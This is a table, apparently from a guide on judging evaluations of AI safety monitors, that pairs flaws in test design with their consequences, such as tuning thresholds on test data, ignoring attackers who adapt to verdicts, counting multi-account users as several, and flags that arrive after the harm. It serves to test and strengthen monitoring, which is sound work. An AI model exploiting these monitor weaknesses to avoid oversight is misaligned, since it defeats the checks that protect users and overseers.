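| Benign cases from ordinary traffic only | The monitor may recognise a subject and block everyone who asks about it |
| Near-perfect separation of attackers from matched controls | A template, text length or generator reveals the label |
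| Thresholds chosen on the test data | The results are too optimistic, and the threshold may fail on new tasks |
| Few completed attacks but also few refusals | The model or agent failed at the tasks for reasons unrelated to safety |
| One try per piece, or only stored attacks | The test leaves out what attackers learn from verdicts |
| Results "per user", with no explanation of how the service identifies users | A person with several accounts counts as several users |
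| Credit for any flag, whenever it comes | Some flags may come after the harm |
| One result for a model sold on several platforms | Some versions may have weaker safeguards, or none of the monitoring |
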